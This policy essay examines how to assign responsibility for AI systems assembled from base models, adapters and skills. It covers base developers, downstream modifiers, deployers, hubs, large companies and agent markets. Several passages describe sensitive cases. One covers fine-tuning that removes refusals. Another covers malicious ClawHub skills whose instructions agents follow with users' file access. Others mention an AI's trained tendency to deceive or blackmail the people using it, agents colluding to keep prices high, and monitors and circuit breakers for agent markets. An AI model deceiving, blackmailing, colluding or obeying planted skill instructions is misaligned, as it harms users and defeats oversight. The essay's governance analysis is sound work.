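The developer of a base model usually knows it best, has the most money and can act before anyone else has a copy. According to Williams and colleagues, a law could require the developer to test how modifications might make the model more dangerous, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and cut off those who break the rules. EU law already imposes similar duties on sellers of certain ingredients for explosives, who must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

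Vetting works for closed models, which customers fine-tune on the developer's own computers. Developers of open-weight models have no customer list and can't withdraw anyone's access, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of these duties would be impractical for such developers. If the law made developers responsible for everything others do with their weights, many would stop publishing them, and harmless users would lose access too.

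A narrower duty avoids most of this problem. Before release, a developer can try the most dangerous modifications itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publish its findings for people who build on the model. It can fairly be held responsible for dangers that this testing would have revealed, but not for a skill that somebody writes two years later. The duty would have to cover companies under common control. Otherwise, as Williams and colleagues point out, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do.

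### The downstream developer

If a modification creates the danger, it seems natural to hold whoever made the modification responsible, as aviation regulators do. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate, which requires showing how the change affects the whole aircraft.

Far more people modify AI models than aircraft, however. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 late that year. The cost of complying would fall hardest on small firms, and some would simply ignore the rules. A workable law therefore needs a trigger that picks out the few modifiers who matter. Williams and colleagues compare more than a dozen, including these:

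| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the downstream developer | Easy to measure, and large firms can afford to comply | Says little about risk |
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and developers can stop just below the line |
| Type of modification, such as altering safeguards | A fairly good sign of some risks | Ignores how large the change is, and new techniques may escape it |
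| Gain in capability | A good sign of some risks | Requires tests, which can only happen after the modification |

A trigger based on size or compute would probably cover Cursor, but only a rule about safeguards would cover someone who removes a model's refusals on a home computer. A capability trigger comes closest to what regulators care about, but people would have to run tests to find out whether the rule applied to them, and most people who write skills would never run them.

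Williams and colleagues' own sketch covers a modifier only if the original model is already regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or have other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the base developer or heavy use of compute. A modifier who meets these conditions would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk is still acceptable.

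One suggested starting point for what counts as heavy use of compute is about 10% of the threshold that brings base models under regulation, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP if that threshold is 10²⁵. For the largest models, this is much stricter than the EU's one-third rule, but it would still not cover ordinary adapters.

The sketch has two gaps. It assumes the base model is regulated, but Kimi K2.5 was probably below the European threshold for systemic risk, so Cursor would not be covered unless the law also treated Composer 2 as a new model. The sketch also does not cover most companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident, which can happen through ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding them is fair, but it leaves the refusals weakened.

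For now, Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, legal duties for base developers, and rules for downstream developers only if enough harm from modified models is found. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Waiting for evidence therefore makes sense only if someone investigates incidents and identifies the exact model involved, as they also recommend.

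### The company that deploys the system

The deployer is often the first party to see all the parts working together. It chose them, it knows what its customers use the system for, and it can switch the system off. In many countries it already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm people. This duty doesn't require lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, but it takes effect only after somebody has been hurt and can prove why.

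In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against relying on rules about how people use AI. The faults that worry them most, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and a company that buys access to a model has little chance of detecting them. The company may even be the victim, and it makes little sense to hold people responsible for preventing an AI system from blackmailing them.

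They also warn that such rules apply too broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Deployers that can't test a base model for hidden faults, such as dangerous knowledge, have a good argument against being held responsible for those faults. The argument is weaker against duties that concern their own choices. They can keep a list of the parts they use, check whether the finished system still refuses harmful requests, and decide whether it may spend money without a person's approval. These duties would cost a small company little, and nobody else is in a position to perform them.

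### Lineage records

Hubs could help oversee assembled systems by recording where models come from and removing harmful parts. A few hubs distribute a large share of public models and skills, so a hub that checks a part once can protect everyone who would have downloaded it.

Records matter most when someone discovers a fault. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied its ingredients and which businesses it sold to, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient back to its supplier and forward to its buyers. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly require downstream developers to record which model they started from and how they changed it.

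Existing records fall well short of this. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card, the document that describes a model to users. Half of these cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Horwitz and colleagues reported that over half of some 1.5 million models had no card at all. Growth in the number of models can't explain the difference, because even if every model added between the two counts had a card, the share would have reached only about 60%. Either uploaders added cards to many older models, or the two groups counted differently.

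A model with a card may still lack a recorded lineage, since most models name no parent and uploaders don't always label merges. Training data is no easier to trace. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, nearly all of which had at least one like from a user. They could link only 26% to a training dataset, even counting datasets named by an ancestor model. Information is also lost when developers build models into applications. Only about 6% of applications built on models with complete licence notices kept those notices.

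The records also contain little information about risks. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated standard inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The required fields, which mostly just identify the model, were always complete. Fields about limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing.

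If each uploader names the parent model nine times out of ten, a chain of five links is fully documented only 59% of the time. A hub could require uploaders to name the parent, but it would also have to check their answers, because people who break a licence have a reason to lie.

Software can fill in some missing model metadata. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a program that infers labels from a model's other details. For example, it can infer that a declared link between two models was a quantization. It doesn't find undeclared parent models, which Horwitz and colleagues propose identifying by examining the models' parameters. Most existing methods for doing this work only on small models or simplified cases, but a fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to those of its base model. A hub that compared each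 upload with a few dozen popular base models would probably find many undeclared derivatives.

### What hubs remove

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the subject's consent. It relies heavily on users to report violations, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes an organised effort to archive over 5,000 models for making such images and re-upload them to Hugging Face. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

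Civitai, a hub for image models, has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing child sexual abuse material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites that figure and adds that Civitai was removing about five to ten models a month.

Removing a file does less good if another site keeps a copy. *Monet* describes an archive that publishes no content policy or procedure for requesting removal. The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face, where the researchers found 3,820 of them in 942 repositories. Only 12% of these repositories carried Hugging Face's warning label for sensitive content. The files came from 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could probably achieve more by acting against accounts than by waiting for reports about individual files. It could also block exact copies of anything it has removed, though changing one parameter would get a file past such a filter.

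### Malicious and faulty skills

A skill can harm the person who installs it, because an agent may follow the skill's instructions and run its code with access to that person's files and accounts. In early 2026 one user of ClawHub, the skill registry for the AI agent OpenClaw, published more than 300 skills that looked like tools for finance or office work. All contained malware, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The security company Koi Research audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the registry grew.

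ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the registry automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it harmless, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks it if it appears malicious. ClawHub also rescans all active skills every day, in case a harmless one has changed.

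By the end of May the registry was using three kinds of scanner and an AI model that weighed their results along with other information. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the verdicts on 67,453 skills:

| Verdict | Skills | Share | No scanner raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 61.9% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 0.3% | 24.3% |

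The researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They warn against using these automatic verdicts to estimate how common malicious skills are. The scanners' disagreement is more informative. Of the flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner. Antivirus programs check files for known malware, while NVIDIA's scanner checks for instructions that give an agent too much power, so each misses most of what the other finds.

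"Suspicious" often means badly documented. One suspicious skill, from a trusted OpenClaw maintainer, controls a television device. It also accepts commands through a messaging app, which its description doesn't make clear, and has no clear check on who sends them. A person would have to judge such cases. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than two years to review all 25,504 suspicious skills. A large company could pay for that, but the review would have to be repeated for each new version.

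Even a perfect scan checks only one part at a time. A hub can't know which adapters and skills a company will combine, so it can't take responsibility for the combination. We can reasonably expect it to keep out known malware and to show what each part does and where it came from. Developers who want to evade these checks can still share files elsewhere, but the checks protect ordinary users, most of whom will keep using the hub because it is convenient.

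### The large company as a whole

Existing rules for frontier AI include similar safety measures but differ on what they govern, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law govern companies. Their sample wording covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to in the current one.

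This trigger avoids most of the problems with counting compute for each model. Nobody has to decide whether failed training runs count, or whether a fine-tuned model with a new scaffold is a new model. The company reports at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and it reports major decisions between those reports.

Banks are a useful comparison for assembled systems. Regulators supervise a bank as an organisation because bad management can quickly make a safe account risky, whereas they approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

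The approach also covers systems that a company assembles internally. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has some. Tests of each model might find little to worry about, but the two could be dangerous together. A rule that applies to the whole company can require it to consider the two together.

The heaviest duties in California's law already depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The article describes rules that would legally bind all frontier developers.

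A company might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a rule for the largest companies will miss many of the people who build with them. A company could make many models like Composer 2 before its spending triggered the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore works best if capability remains concentrated. They acknowledge that they have no very good solution to this gap in coverage. They suggest protecting critical infrastructure against attack, and they warn that controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

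### Rules for markets of agents

If agents from many owners buy work from each other, the market's operator can also have duties. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, warns that general ability might first appear in a network of agents and proposes controlled markets with several layers of protection.

Before an agent could trade, its owner would register a digital identity for it that nobody can forge, tied to a verified person or company. The agent would also register a role, such as analysing data, and could use only the tools and information for that role. It would have to put down a deposit to accept a risky job. An independent AI judge would check the work, and the agent would lose the deposit if the judge found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Its record would affect which jobs it could get later.

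Other protections apply to the market as a whole. A permanent log would let investigators trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose abnormally fast. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, and people would approve consequential actions. Monitors would also look for groups of agents that suddenly become able to solve much harder problems.

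*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicit map of who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry a penalty. The reason given is that agents that behave well alone can still learn to collude, for example by keeping prices high, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that much of this doesn't exist yet. Somebody would have to verify the owners of millions of agents, build AI judges that other agents can't fool, and settle who is liable when a group of agents causes harm. The Model Context Protocol can't enforce its own rule on user consent.

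Human approval would also be expensive. If a market had a million transactions a day, 1% needed approval, and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless buyers paid extra for certified work. Whoever controlled the identity register and the judges would have great power over everyone else.

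The hardest problem may be that the market's rules bind only the agents inside it. Owners would have little reason to join if their agents could do the same business on the open internet. The plan would probably need banks and large suppliers to refuse orders from unregistered agents.

### One assembled system under each rule

Suppose a company with eight employees sells an assistant to veterinary clinics in Europe. The assistant uses an open-weight base model that a foreign developer trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, along with two adapters. A student published the first adapter, which adds veterinary knowledge, and an anonymous account published the second, which gives the model a warmer tone. A freelance programmer wrote a skill that orders medicines from a wholesaler. The company put the parts together in a week and tested the assistant on 50 sample questions.

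A vet then accidentally enters a dose ten times too high. With only the first adapter, the model would have corrected the mistake. But the second adapter makes the model more inclined to agree with the user, and the skill sends the order without asking for confirmation. An animal dies, even though every part worked as described.

| Where the duty falls | Who would owe what | What the rule would miss |
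|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The foreign developer tests likely modifications before release and publishes the model's limits | It never hears of the adapters or the skill |
| Downstream developer, as Williams and colleagues sketch it | Nobody owes anything if regulation of base models starts at 10²⁵ FLOP | The whole system |
| Deployer | The company tests the finished assistant, lists its parts and pays for harm it carelessly causes | Faults in the base model that it can't detect |
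| Hub and registry | The hub asks for each adapter's parent and training data, and the registry scans the skill | The combination of parts |
| Large AI company | Nobody owes anything if none of the parties spends $1 billion a year | The whole system |

Regulating the base model would not by itself make anyone responsible under Williams and colleagues' sketch. The student, the anonymous uploader and the company did not knowingly alter the safeguards, and none of them had a clear warning of unacceptable risk. If the base model came from a company that spends over $1 billion, that company would have to report its models' dangerous abilities, but these would not include mistakenly ordering medicine.

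Only the deployer's duties would probably have prevented this accident. A test with deliberately wrong doses could have revealed the problem, and a confirmation step would have given the vet a chance to notice the mistake. The company might still be too small to pay for the damage, so a law that relies on it should probably require insurance. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest insurance for agent markets, because insurers can charge more for risky systems or refuse to cover them.

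Now suppose somebody finds a wrong dose in the student's training data. The student has no duty to tell anyone and may not know who uses the adapter. The hub could post a recall notice on the adapter's page. A company with an up-to-date list of parts could remove the adapter that afternoon, while one without a list might not realise it was affected. If a company had merged the adapter into the base model and published the result without naming either, the people using that copy would probably never find out.

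None of the five rules deals well with somebody who downloads the same base model, adds a chemistry adapter and a search tool, and runs the system at home to plan an attack. That person won't register, and because no company assembled the system, nobody would have a duty to test it. The base developer and the hub could still have made the parts less dangerous before the download.
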